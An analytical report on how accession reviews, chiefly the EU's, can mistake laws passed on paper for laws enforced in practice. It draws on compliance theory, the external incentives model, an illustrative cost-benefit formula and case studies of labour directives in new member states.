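# Paper compliance and real implementation in reviews of states seeking membership

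## How accession reviews work and what they can miss

In an accession review, an international body examines a state that is seeking membership. Reviewers compare the state's laws, institutions and conduct with the body's rules, and the existing members then decide whether to admit it. Most research on these reviews concerns the European Union (EU), and much of it is about paper compliance, in which a state adopts the required rules without applying them.

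In a hypothetical case, a state wants to join a body whose members control exports of sensitive technology. Its parliament copies the body's model export-control law, which requires firms to get a licence before shipping listed goods abroad. The trade ministry appoints two licensing officers. Over the next three years, the officers reject no applications and nobody opens an investigation.

A reviewer who reads only statutes would record the law, the date it took effect, the list of controlled goods, the penalties, and the name of the licensing authority. All of it would match the model because parliament copied it. The reviewer might learn about the two officers by asking for a staff list, but would still miss the three years without a refusal or an investigation, because no statute records that.

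Those zeros don't prove much on their own. Two officers are plenty if firms applied for eleven licences, all for harmless shipments, but probably not if they applied for four thousand. The reviewer needs to know how many applications came in and, ideally, what left the country without a licence. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes the same problem across the whole field. Nobody is sure what denominator to use for a "rate" of compliance with standing treaty rules, so researchers who look at the same conduct can disagree vehemently about whether law governs most of it.

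### From rule to result

After a state adopts a rule, several things must happen before the rule achieves its intended result. The table lists them, the evidence relevant to each, and what that evidence would show in the invented state.

| Step | Evidence | The invented state |
|---|---|---|
| The state adopts the law | Official gazette; the state's own notification | Done |
| The law says what the body's rule requires (legal conformity) | Article-by-article comparison by lawyers | Done |
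| The authority has the staff, skills, money, powers and independence to apply it (institutional capacity) | Budgets, staff lists, appointment rules, interviews | Two officers; nobody knows whether that is enough |
| Officials, courts and firms apply the law (practical implementation) | Licence decisions, inspections, prosecutions, surveys of firms, covert tests | No refusals, no investigations |
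| The harm falls | Measurements of the harm itself, such as controlled goods turning up with forbidden buyers | Unknown |

Enforcement, meaning the inspection, investigation and punishment that make people follow a law, belongs in the fourth row. It is the part of practical implementation that the invented state most obviously lacks.

There is less evidence on how laws work in practice than on whether they have been adopted. Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016), in *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, measured the adoption, legal conformity and practical implementation of EU directives separately. (A directive is an EU law that each member must write into its own national law, a process that EU lawyers call transposition.) For adoption, they could use the notifications that governments send to Brussels, which are plentiful but self-reported, and governments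 have reasons to exaggerate. For the other two measures, they relied on expert evaluations, mostly by consultancies, that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had paid for. They found usable evaluations of legal conformity for 65 directives, but of practical implementation for only 24. Academic work on EU implementation is also strongly focused on whether national law conforms, according to Thomann and Sager's *Moving beyond legal compliance*.

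A failure at one step can block a later one. EU anti-discrimination directives shift the burden of proof to the defendant, who must show that no unequal treatment took place. An evaluation that Zhelyazkova and colleagues cite found that some countries had never added this shift to their official court procedures, which made it harder for their courts to apply the principle of equal treatment. A reviewer who checked only whether an equal-treatment act existed would have missed this gap.

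Even full compliance with a rule may not achieve the rule's purpose. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites the International Whaling Convention, whose parties kept fully to the quotas its commission set. The whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes nevertheless consider compliance a fair first approximation of effectiveness, since states usually write treaties to improve something. That seems right as a default, but it means the admitting body must design its model law well. If the law is badly designed, a new member that applies it honestly will still not achieve its purpose.

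Simmons uses "implementation" for the adoption of domestic rules, whereas scholars of the EU use "practical implementation" for what officials and courts do with those rules afterwards. "The state has implemented the agreement" can therefore mean either that parliament passed a law or that inspectors apply it.

### Decoupling

Decoupling is a lasting separation between an organisation's formal rules and its daily conduct. Sociologists of organisations proposed a theory in 1977 to explain why it lasts. Organisations need the approval of outsiders such as funders and regulators, and they win it by having the departments, procedures and policies that outsiders regard as proper. These often fit the actual work badly or clash with each other, and close checking would put the mismatch on record. Managers therefore keep inspection light and goals vague, and leave staff to sort out the work informally.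 A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats and pays less attention to how many it cures.

This can happen without anyone lying. A trade ministry could sincerely value its export-control law, show it to visitors, and never ask what the two officers actually do. The theory also applies to the visitors. Accrediting agencies and government departments tend to accept credentials at face value, because real inspection is troublesome and implies distrust. An accession body whose members want to admit the candidate for strategic reasons is in much the same position, which is a reason to ask who chose the evidence as well as what it contains.

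Zhelyazkova and colleagues point out that a state in the EU can decouple by transposing a directive on time but with a law that falls short of it, or without changing its practice. Falkner and Treib (2007), in *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, call the countries where law routinely goes unapplied a "world of dead letters". They include two of the EU's older members as well as the four newer ones they studied, so the problem is not limited to new members.

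*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a later review of research on organisations, argues that a different gap has become more common and matters more, in which organisations carry out their policies but the policies do little for the goal. The whaling quotas would be an example. The review warns that monitoring can make this gap worse where nobody knows how the policies affect the goal, because organisations grow more complex, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals. An accession body runs that risk if it answers every doubt about a candidate by demanding another action plan.

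### Unwilling states and incapable ones

The file would not show why the licensing office in the invented state does nothing. The minister may have told it to leave a well-connected exporter alone, or its officers may be unable to tell a controlled component from an ordinary one.

*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) describes two schools of thought on why states fail to comply with agreements. The enforcement school holds that governments weigh their interests. A government may benefit from signing an agreement but not from complying with it, and it will shirk if the gains exceed what it would lose by getting caught. This school recommends monitoring and sanctions. The management school, to which Chayes and Chayes belong, holds that states generally mean to comply but fall short because they lack money or administrative reach, or because the rule is unclear. It recommends help with capacity,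 authoritative interpretation of the rules, and openness about who is doing what.

The dispute is partly about why states keep most treaties even though sanctions are rare. Management scholars see good intentions. Their opponents reply that most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway, so a good record under easy treaties is almost no evidence of how states will behave under hard ones. This reply is strong in the case of accession, where the commitments are hard. A candidate for the EU must adopt a whole body of law, and a government that joins an export-control regime is expected to turn away paying customers.

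Tallberg concludes that the schools describe complementary tools. He finds that EU members have both motives to defect and shortages of capacity, and he credits the EU's success in ending detected violations to measures that escalate from funding and guidance through monitoring and court proceedings to sanctions. The court proceedings apply to members, whereas the EU's main lever over a candidate is membership itself. In the external incentives model, the candidate's government weighs membership against the domestic burden of adopting the rules. Schmälter's *Willing and able?* makes a stricter claim about civil liberties in EU states, that willingness and capability are each necessary for compliance and together are sufficient.

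In *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans* (2022), the European Court of Auditors examined a programme with about €700 million for the rule of law over seven years. It judged the overall effect on fundamental reforms to be small and gave insufficient political will as a key reason. It identified limited administrative capacity as a separate cause of stalled projects.

A reviewer who misjudges why an office isn't doing its job will recommend the wrong remedy. Training helps if the office lacks the ability, but if the minister doesn't want the job done, the officers will be better qualified and still have no work. The two causes can also overlap, since a government that dislikes investigations can underfund the office that conducts them. One possible test is to offer the missing staff and money. If the government turns down the help, or accepts it and still blocks every case,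 the reviewer has evidence of unwillingness that a staff list wouldn't show.

### How the European Union reviews a candidate

The EU set its conditions for entry at a summit in Copenhagen in 1993. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU, and it must be able to take on the obligations of membership. These include the acquis, the body of EU law that a candidate must adopt before joining.

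The EU expects candidates to be able to implement the acquis as well as pass it into national law. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (1995), from its December meeting in Madrid, called for conditions that would allow candidates to integrate gradually, including "the adjustment of their administrative structures". The EU has since treated this phrase as a requirement of administrative capacity. EUR-Lex's *Accession criteria (Copenhagen criteria)*, a page of the EU's official legal database, counts Madrid as strengthening the criteria and lists the capacity to "effectively implement" EU law. The European Parliament's fact sheet *The Enlargement of the Union* paraphrases the same criterion with the word "adopting" and leaves out capacity. The fact sheet's wording corresponds to the first row of the table above, and EUR-Lex's to the third and fourth.

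A state applies to the Council, where the member governments sit, and the Council asks the Commission for an opinion. The Commission sends the applicant a questionnaire. The answers are a core part of the Commission's information, but not the only part (European Commission, 2022). If the opinion is favourable, the heads of government may grant candidate status, and the Council may later open negotiations. Both decisions must be unanimous.

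The next stage is screening, in which the Commission and the candidate go through EU law (the acquis) together, in 33 chapters grouped into six clusters, according to the European Commission's *What is the Screening Process and how does it work?* (2022). The Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina, a candidate country, describes the purpose as learning the acquis and finding where national legislation needs amending. Screening therefore deals mostly with legal texts, because much of the national law whose implementation could be checked does not exist yet.

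The European Commission's report on each chapter recommends either opening talks at once or first setting benchmarks, which are conditions a candidate must meet before a stage of the talks opens or closes. Most chapters also have closing benchmarks. The two chapters that cover the courts, fundamental rights and internal security open early and close last. For these chapters, the Commission's *Steps towards joining* also describes a plan for interim benchmarks, based on how far the candidate has carried out an action plan.

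Benchmarks can take a review beyond statutes. One might require an anti-corruption law, while another might require a track record, meaning evidence over time that the law is used, such as investigations, final convictions and confiscated assets. The invented state's export law would meet the first kind of benchmark but not the second. The Commission also reports on each country every year, and ministers base their discussions on these reports.

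No chapter closes until every member government is satisfied. When all the chapters have closed, the two sides write an accession treaty, which needs the consent of the European Parliament, the unanimous approval of the Council, and ratification by the candidate and every existing member.

Because member states must agree unanimously, a state's progress towards membership is a poor guide to what the reviewers found. Bosnia and Herzegovina became a candidate in December 2022 although, by the European Parliament's account, it had failed to deliver on most of the 14 priorities the Commission had set for opening talks. North Macedonia waited years for its negotiations to open, mainly because of a dispute with Bulgaria over identity, language and history.

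### Reviews for artificial intelligence

AI chip export controls require firms to get a government licence before sending the advanced processors used to build and run AI systems to certain countries or customers. AI security means protecting AI models, and the chips and research behind them, from theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. If states pooled chips or models in a joint AI project, they would depend on how well each new member handled both in practice, because one member that let chips be resold or a model be copied could undo all the other members' precautions.

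No international AI body is known to run an entry review that tests whether states' compliance on paper is matched by real implementation. Twenty-nine states became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization by signing an agreement in July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no examination of their laws or conduct. In November, officials from ten states, including Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

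That same week the US Commerce Department released a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that names Singapore as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of chip diversion. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going there, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The designation means that Washington was unwilling to accept a signature as evidence that the chips would not be diverted, though it does not establish that Singapore's government fails to enforce its own rules.

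## Why a candidate may pass laws and leave them unenforced

Signing a declaration is easy for a government. Passing a law is somewhat harder, and applying that law to a well-connected exporter can be very hard. The external incentives model, which many scholars use to explain how candidates for EU membership behave, starts from difficulties like these. The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier set it out in *Governance by conditionality* (2004) and in a book the following year. They have since asked how well it fits countries and periods it was not designed for.

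### The bargain

In the model, the EU and the candidate's government bargain. The EU sets conditions and offers a reward, which can be anything from money or technical help to full membership. The government accepts if the reward is worth more than what it would lose at home by meeting the conditions. If it refuses or falls short, the EU usually withholds the reward and adds no further punishment. The EU has more bargaining power because the candidate needs the deal more.

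*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017), a conference paper in which the two revisit their model, names four conditions that decide whether this works:

- **The size and speed of the reward.** Large, material and imminent rewards work best. Membership attracts a government more than a trade agreement does, but much less if it is fifteen years away.
- **The clarity of the conditions.** Governments that don't know exactly what the EU wants tend to delay, do too little or do the wrong thing. They also need to know which demands the EU will not drop.
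- **Credibility.** The government must believe both that the EU will admit it if it complies and that the EU will keep it out if it doesn't.
- **Adoption costs.** A government may lose votes, coalition partners or office. Groups able to block the reform may resist it. The state may also lack the money or expertise.

The EU has difficulty making both its promise of membership and its threat of exclusion credible at the same time. If it hardly needs a candidate, it can easily threaten to shut the candidate out, but the candidate may doubt that it will ever be let in. As talks advance and the EU spends more on preparing the candidate, the promise becomes easier to believe and the threat harder. Disagreement among the member states makes both less credible.

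Adopting EU rules can also leave a government better off overall. The government may want a reform anyway and use the EU's demands to push it past opponents at home.

The EU can reward a candidate only for what it observes. If its reviewers cannot tell whether a law is enforced, a calculating government can pass the law, avoid the burden of enforcing it, and still receive the reward.

### Persuasion and borrowed solutions

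Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier tested their model against two rivals. In the social learning model, the EU persuades a government that EU rules are legitimate, and the government adopts them because it thinks a European state should. *Europeanization beyond Europe* (Schimmelfennig, 2012) lists circumstances that should help: an unfamiliar and uncertain situation, a wish to belong to Europe, frequent contact with EU officials, and rules that fit national traditions. In the lesson-drawing model, a government unhappy with how things work at home adopts an EU rule because it expects the rule to solve the problem.

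A minister who believes in export controls, or who badly wants to stop smuggling, would still want the law applied after the reviewers left. So if officials can apply a law but consistently don't, the rival explanations, persuasion and lesson-drawing, are poor explanations of why parliament passed it.

Social learning may explain failed compliance better than the incentives model does. *Fake, Partial and Imposed Compliance* (Noutcheva, 2007) argues that the EU's policy in the Western Balkans lacked a strong normative justification, and that this reduced compliance with demands that touched on state sovereignty. A defender of the incentives model could answer that giving way to an unpopular demand loses votes, so a demand's lack of legitimacy is one more adoption cost. It is hard to see what evidence would decide between these two explanations.

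### The record among candidates

The model worked best for the countries it was first applied to, the Central and Eastern European states that joined in 2004 and 2007. They adopted EU rules only selectively until the EU offered them membership, after which its conditions became the main reason for adoption. On democracy and rights, the outcome depended on how credible those conditions were and how much compliance would hurt the government politically. On technical rules, it depended on how credible and clear the conditions were, and political harm mattered much less. Social learning and lesson-drawing explained rule adoption mostly where there was no offer of membership.

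These findings about adoption may explain why parliaments pass laws, but they leave open whether inspectors enforce them. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier conceded that adoption had often been superficial, and Schimmelfennig's 2012 review describes membership as a lever that gets applicants to adopt EU rules "at least formally".

The Western Balkans and Turkey are a harder test of the model because only some of the conditions changed. The reward was still full membership. The threat of exclusion was about as credible as before, because the EU accounted for almost three quarters of the Western Balkans' trade, while the region accounted for around one per cent of the EU's imports. But the promise of membership was weaker, because voters in the EU had tired of enlargement and individual members used their vetoes in disputes with their neighbours. Reform was also more difficult, since many of these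 states were poor, some had recently been at war, and their governments had more power and patronage to lose. The model therefore predicts slower and shallower reform, which is what Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier find.

The timing of reform in two countries suggests that candidates do more when membership seems likely. North Macedonia, then called Macedonia, became a candidate in 2005 and passed many laws. The Commission repeatedly recommended opening talks, but Greece blocked them from 2009 over the country's name. Reform slowed from 2010, sped up briefly when a settlement seemed possible in 2012 and 2013, and then slowed again. Turkey became a candidate in 1999, carried out reforms, and began talks in 2005. By 2017 about half of its negotiating chapters were frozen, and its government had been undoing reforms for several years. Turkey's early reforms are weaker evidence than they look, though,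 because the new governing party had its own reasons to limit the power of the old state establishment and may have had almost nothing to lose by adopting them.

Governments also took politically painful steps when the reward was close and specific. Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia once the EU made the start of membership talks depend on the arrest of a wanted general. It arrested a former prime minister from the governing party as the talks neared their end. Serbia entered a dialogue with Kosovo in 2011 after the EU made clear that Serbia's progress toward membership would otherwise be blocked, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status.

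All this is reasonable evidence that credibility matters, but the 2017 paper contains no original research. It interprets other studies, some by its own authors, and its four conditions are loose enough to fit many outcomes after the fact. Bosnia and Kosovo both had distant rewards, powerful blocking groups and weak states, so we cannot tell from their failure to reform which of these mattered. In the published version of the paper (2019), Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier acknowledge that their conditions are highly abstract and need to be specified for each context before anyone can test them well. The model also did not predict how well the new members would comply with EU market law after joining.

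In *Money, Power, Glory*, Richter and Wunsch observe that Western Balkan governments have gradually improved their formal compliance while their democracies have stagnated or declined. They argue that cost-benefit explanations do not account for this gap, and attribute it to state capture, in which a small group uses public institutions for its private advantage. They think the EU's conditions have made state capture worse. Their summary, *How EU conditionality entrenches state capture in the Western Balkans*, describes how rapid market liberalisation without a full legal framework enriched a few people, who then bought political influence. It adds that pressure from above left little room for domestic debate, and that meetings with senior European politicians gave the rulers prestige.

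A cost-benefit theory can explain the split between law and practice, since a government that can collect part of the reward just for passing laws has good reason to stop there. *The European Union and democratization in Central and Southeastern Europe since 1989* (Sedelmeier, 2019) argues that the more a government relies on illiberal methods to stay in power, the less influence the EU has over it. Richter and Wunsch identify an effect that the simple model leaves out. If the accession process itself enriches and flatters the people who would lose from honest enforcement, adoption costs rise as the talks go on.

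*Reform Without Transformation* (2025) keeps the incentives model but distinguishes reforms by how much governments stand to lose from them. Most Western Balkan governments lose fairly little by aligning laws and building up offices, but a lot by breaking up patronage networks or giving ground on sovereignty. By November 2025 Albania had opened all 33 of its negotiating chapters in little more than a year, yet it had persistent problems with judicial efficiency, corruption prevention and media independence. Montenegro had also opened 33, and the director of its anti-corruption agency was under indictment for abuse of office and corruption. The article nevertheless classes Montenegro's reforms as real but fragile, and Albania's as real with mixed outcomes. *From Norms to Noise* (BiEPAG, 2025), a policy paper on the region, is harsher. It accepts that the formal integration of both countries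 has progressed but says that the quality and credibility of reforms have not.

*The External Incentives Model Embedded* (Buscaneanu and Li, 2024) divides costs in a similar way, separating regulatory costs, which come with technical EU rules, from transformation costs, which come with democratic reform. It applies the model to Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. The EU's neighbourhood policy covered these five countries without explicitly offering them membership, although Ukraine and Moldova became candidates in 2022 and Georgia in 2023. The study combines case comparisons with a statistical analysis of the five countries over time. Higher transformation costs were associated with lower levels of democracy, and countries where the benefits of transformation exceeded the costs tended to consolidate democracy. TU Dresden's summary of the study (2023) adds that informal institutions,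 which are long-lived and resist change, are a major source of transformation costs.

This extends the model, but five countries are a small sample, and the outcome measured is a country's level of democracy, which is weak evidence of whether officials apply a particular law. The distinction between the two costs is still useful for the invented state with its export-control law. Copying the list of controlled goods is a regulatory cost, while refusing a licence to the president's brother-in-law under the same statute is closer to a transformation cost.

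### When applying the law pays

None of these studies calculates how good a review must be before a government prefers applying a law to merely passing it. The following extension of Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a government will pass the law in any case and is deciding whether to apply it.

- R is what membership is worth to the government.
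- cP is the extra cost of applying the law, on top of the cost of passing it.
- q is the chance that the review fails a state that complies only on paper.
- f is the chance that the review fails a state that really applies the law.
- p is the chance of admission after passing the review.
- w is the chance of admission after failing it.

A state that applies the law passes with probability 1 − f and fails with probability f. Its overall chance of admission is therefore (1 − f)p + fw. For a paper complier, the chance is (1 − q)p + qw. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (q − f)(p − w), which is how much applying the law improves the state's chance of getting in. Multiplied by R, this gives the expected gain, and real implementation pays at least as well as paper compliance when

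(q − f)(p − w)R ≥ cP

If R is 100, cP is 30, p is 0.9 and w is 0.1, the left-hand side is 80(q − f), so q − f must be at least 0.375. A review that wrongly fails one honest state in ten must then catch at least 47.5 per cent of paper compliers. If p falls to 0.5, because existing members may veto a candidate that has done everything right, q − f must be at least 0.75, and a review that wrongly fails the same share of honest states must catch at least 85 per cent of paper compliers.

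| Situation | p | w | Smallest q − f that makes applying the law pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review mostly decides admission | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Doubtful promise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Political admission likely | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Admission nearly settled in advance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5, which is impossible |

A political admission, in which members let in a state that failed its review, raises w and weakens the incentive exactly as much as an equal fall in p. Romania and Bulgaria joined in 2007 although they clearly lagged the 2004 entrants on corruption and the rule of law. *Reform Without Transformation* attributes their admission to security concerns, including instability in Kosovo and Russian influence in Bulgaria, and argues that such inconsistency encourages Western Balkan governments to comply partially or fake compliance. The members may have had good reasons, but later candidates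 could see that a state could fail the review and still be admitted.

The war in Ukraine has made membership a security question again. According to *Reform Without Transformation*, Schimmelfennig now argues that enlargement for geopolitical reasons strengthens the promise of membership but weakens the threat to withhold it. These effects can cancel out in the formula. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and w from 0.1 to 0.4, the gap between them is still 0.4, and q − f must still reach 0.75. The candidate is then much more likely to get in but has no more reason to apply the law.

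If reviewers read only statutes, they fail paper compliers and true compliers equally often, because both have the same statutes. Then q equals f, the left-hand side of the formula is zero, and no reward is large enough to compensate. Extra strictness doesn't help if it applies to all candidates alike. If every candidate fails, for example, q still equals f. A larger reward can compensate when the review distinguishes only weakly between paper and true compliers. With q − f at 0.2 and the first row's values of p and w, R would have to be 187.5 instead of 100. In a real review, q and f depend on what the reviewers sample and how.

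Preferring real implementation to paper compliance is not enough. Complying must also be worth its full cost, or the government will do neither. If cL is the cost of passing the law, this separate condition is

[(1 − f)p + fw]R ≥ cL + cP

Suppose that passing the law costs 20 and that f is 0.1. Honest compliance then costs 50 in all, which is worthwhile in the first row of the table, where its expected reward is 82. With the doubtful promise, the expected reward is only 46, so the government would leave the process rather than apply the law, even if the review caught every paper complier. In the third row, where political admission is likely, the expected reward is 86. That government will stay in the process, but unless the review is very good, it will pass the law and leave it unenforced.

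This arithmetic ignores that real reviews are repeated and have more than two grades, and that governments can apply a law to small firms and spare large ones. Nobody knows p or w precisely, including the members who will vote. R also depends on whose valuation of membership is used. A prime minister who expects to be out of office before accession may value membership at half of what the country would gain, and halving R doubles the q − f required. Bolkvadze's dissertation on Moldova and Georgia examines how incumbents' time horizons and political fragmentation shaped their response to EU-promoted reforms.

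### Governments that cannot apply the law

The formula assumes a government could apply the law if it chose to, but some can't, at least not before the review. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier treat lack of capacity as one kind of adoption cost. They found that it was not a major issue for the Central and Eastern European candidates, but allowed that it might be for others. Börzel (2011) gives it a much larger role in the Western Balkans, arguing that limited statehood there undermines compliance with EU rules.

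Treating incapacity as a very high cP correctly predicts paper compliance, but it misleadingly suggests that a better review or a bigger reward would produce enforcement. A state that cannot train enough inspectors in time, however much it spends, would fail a better review rather than start enforcing its laws.

Trends over time offer a crude way to distinguish lack of capacity from unwillingness. Between 2003 and 2015, the Western Balkans and Turkey improved more steadily in government effectiveness and regulatory quality than in the rule of law and democratic accountability, according to the World Bank governance indicators that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier use. If capacity had been the main obstacle, one would expect the rule of law to improve along with the administration. Its less steady progress suggests unwillingness, at least on the political conditions. However, these are regional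 averages of broad indicators, and they could easily hide a lack of competent staff in a particular licensing office.

The model's most striking successes also involve actions that a government can take with a few decisions at the top, such as arresting a general or opening a dialogue with a neighbour. A few decisions at the top cannot ensure that thousands of licence applications are handled properly. The development scholars Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call this kind of work "transaction intensive" and find the most persistent failure there. Their paper *Looking Like a State* (2012) describes how weak states engage in isomorphic mimicry, copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function.

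In Mozambique, donors and the government rebuilt the system for managing public money. On a standard donor assessment, the indicators for changes in laws and forms averaged a B, while those for actual practice averaged a C. Ministry officials said the new laws were part of the problem. The laws required management skills that the ministries didn't have, and nobody had asked the officials what kind of system they needed. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission paid for a state-of-the-art courthouse that was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew.

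More money and training did not necessarily help. A survey team found 48 per cent of teachers absent from rural schools in several Indian states in 1996. The central government then expanded school budgets, hiring and teacher training across the country. When the team went back in 2008, its preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent.

The problem also occurs in richer countries, although most of these examples come from countries much poorer than any EU candidate. On the commercial risk ratings that Pritchett and colleagues use, Romania was among the thirty or so worst-rated countries for bureaucratic quality, and Bulgaria and Albania were among the worst-rated for corruption. Romania and Bulgaria had already joined the EU by the end of the period the ratings cover.

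Mimicry can also reflect incentives as well as a lack of capacity. *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock) describes governments that "pretend to reform", and the 2012 paper argues that mimicry can be the optimal strategy for an organisation whose funders reward appearances. This calculation resembles the one in the formula with q close to f, except that ministries and their managers make it as well as the cabinet. A state that starts out incapable may find that looking capable brings nearly the same rewards as being capable, which leaves it little reason to learn. Donors encourage this when they measure their own success by training sessions held and reforms passed.

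They also tend to build what Pritchett and colleagues call cocoons, separate units with their own money and staff that succeed while the surrounding ministry stays the same. A reviewer taken to such a unit would see real work and could wrongly conclude that the rest of the ministry works too.

Pritchett and colleagues see some promise in a form of aid called Cash on Delivery. The donor and the government agree on a measurable result, the government chooses how to reach it, and the donor pays only after a third party has checked the result. If the agreed result were teacher attendance, an education ministry would gain nothing from a new organisation chart unless teachers came to work. A ministry that did not know how to achieve this would go unpaid and would still need help.

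## Case studies of EU law in the new member states

If a government can get most of the reward just for passing laws, the states that joined the EU in 2004 should have entered with the required laws passed but weakly enforced. A project led by Falkner and Treib found roughly this pattern in four of them: the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. In 2005 and 2006 the researchers interviewed ministry officials, checked their answers with unions, employers and campaign groups, and held focus groups with people directly concerned with the laws.

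The case studies cover three directives in each of four countries, making twelve cases. The Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, and guarantees rest periods and annual leave. The Equal Treatment Directive bans sex discrimination at work, and the Employment Framework Directive bans discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation.

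### Laws passed, mostly on time

*Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States* (Falkner 2010) reports that in ten of twelve cases in the new member states, the state passed an essentially correct law more or less on time. In an earlier project on six labour directives in the fifteen older member states (the EU-15), fewer than a third of cases had gone as well. The two failures in the new member states were both in the Czech Republic, where parliament could not agree on an anti-discrimination act. Hungary and Slovenia went well beyond what the equality directives required.

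The comparison slightly overstates how well the newcomers did. Only the Working Time Directive was in both studies, and all four newcomers already limited working hours, so they needed few new provisions. Falkner and Treib also attribute the good record partly to the Commission's pressure on candidates.

Parliaments debated and adapted the EU's text rather than simply copying it. Slovakia's centre-right government used all the flexibility that the Working Time Directive offered, while Czech unions and a centre-left government held out for stricter rules. Slovakia's Christian Democrats fought the protection of gay employees so hard that the bill passed only with opposition votes. Enforcement turned out to be weak despite these fights, which a reviewer might take as a sign that politicians expected the laws to matter.

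### Five failures of enforcement

Many employees worked beyond the legal limit because they needed the extra pay, and hospital shifts far exceeded it. Employers avoided hiring younger women who might become pregnant. Falkner and Treib traced most of these problems to five weaknesses, which they found after accession. But the same weaknesses hindered purely national laws, so a reviewer in 2002 could have looked for them by checking how well inspectors and courts enforced the existing limits on working hours.

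Employees rarely sued. Many did not know their rights, and others feared for their jobs, although the equality directives forbid retaliation. Suing an employer was also unfamiliar in countries that had introduced individual court actions only after 1989. Before accession, a reviewer could have counted lawsuits over hours and discrimination, but a low count could also mean that employers obeyed the law. Asking a sample of employees what the legal limit on working hours was, and how long they had worked the previous week, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The Commission has a similar problem with member states, because it depends partly on domestic groups to report violations. Falkner thinks it lacks information about many, if not most, of the violations in social policy.

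Unions and other civil groups were too weak to help much. In 2004, 17 per cent of employees in Hungary belonged to a union, 31 per cent in Slovakia and 44 per cent in Slovenia. The Czech figure was 22 per cent in 2003, while in Denmark and Sweden it was around 80 per cent. Only Hungary let organisations start discrimination cases without an individual victim, under certain conditions. A reviewer could easily have looked up union membership and the rules on who may sue. But membership is a rough guide, because a far higher share of employees belonged to unions in Slovenia than in Hungary, and Slovenia still had much the same trouble. The number of cases that unions had backed would have been more informative.

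The equality directives also call for a public body that advises victims and publishes independent reports. The bodies that existed were little known and lacked money and standing, and the Czech Republic had not managed to create a proper one. A reviewer could have seen the Czech gap before accession. In Slovenia and Slovakia, however, the anti-discrimination acts came only days or weeks after accession, so a reviewer would have had no enforcement record to examine. A reviewer could have checked at most the planned budget, the number of posts and who would appoint the head. The only way to see such a new institution at work is to postpone the decision on membership.

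Courts were slow in some of the countries. A first ruling in a labour case usually took about a year in Slovenia, fourteen months in Slovakia, one to two years in Hungary and up to three years in the Czech Republic. Falkner and Treib regard a year as fairly normal for Western Europe but think two or three years deters people from suing. Czech courts also often disagreed with each other in similar cases.

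Slow labour cases were probably the easiest failure to spot in advance. *Thematic feature* (2004), from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, sets out Hungary's answers to a questionnaire on the number, cost and length of labour cases. The agency's network sent out the questionnaire in March 2004, two months before Hungary joined the EU. According to a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, one Hungarian employment dispute had taken six years and eight months to pass through three levels of court by July 2002. One case is weak evidence of how long cases took on average, but it was a good reason to ask.

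The labour inspectorates would have been the easiest to misjudge, because a reviewer who checked only the number of inspectors and their legal powers would have found little wrong. But the inspectors spent most of their time on workplace safety and undeclared work, and many had technical backgrounds and little expertise in working-time or equality law. A reviewer would have needed inspection logs sorted by subject, along with the inspectors' qualifications, to see this. Employee representatives, especially in Slovakia and Slovenia, also accused inspectors of being too close to employers and deliberately sparing firms in financial trouble. Staff lists and logs would not show whether this was true, but an outside team could have inspected some of the same firms again and compared the results.

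Falkner and Treib blame strained economies, poorly resourced courts and badly organised inspectorates, and reject a lack of political will as the main obstacle. Their evidence seems more mixed. Hungary and the Czech Republic were trying to strengthen their inspectorates, but Slovakia's government was cutting the number of inspectors. An inspector who deliberately spares a firm also could act but chooses not to.

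### What the interviews can support

Interviews often reveal causes that official records leave out. An annual report would not mention, for example, that inspectors are lenient with struggling firms. Interviewees can also say whether a case was typical, which the documents on that case cannot show.

Interviews are much worse at showing how common a problem is. The twelve cases cannot show what share of employees worked more than 48 hours, or how many firms turned away young women. Union officials have reasons to complain about inspectors, and ministry officials have reasons to defend them. A different researcher wrote each country's chapter in the project's book, *Compliance in the Enlarged European Union* (Falkner and Treib 2008), so some differences between countries may come from the researchers. Some of the equality laws were only a year or two old during the fieldwork and may have gone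 unused because they were new.

A study of three employment directives also cannot show how a state handles the rest of EU law. Enforcement of rules on working hours and discrimination depends heavily on individuals willing to complain, whereas a licensing office can refuse an export without a complaint. Falkner and Treib expect the pattern to extend beyond a few policy areas because its causes lie in courts, bureaucracies and civil society. This is plausible for courts, which hear all kinds of cases, but less so for labour inspectors.

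Research on other fields gives some reason for caution. *Implementace environmentalni politiky EU v Ceske republice*, a Czech article on six environmental directives, found some difficulties but more varied results than pessimists had predicted. Druláková and Přikryl (2016), in *The Implementation of Sanctions Imposed by the European Union*, found that the Czech Republic and Slovakia differed considerably in the timing of legislation and the quality of practice. The two countries had looked much alike on employment law. Later statistical comparisons found social policy to be an exception.

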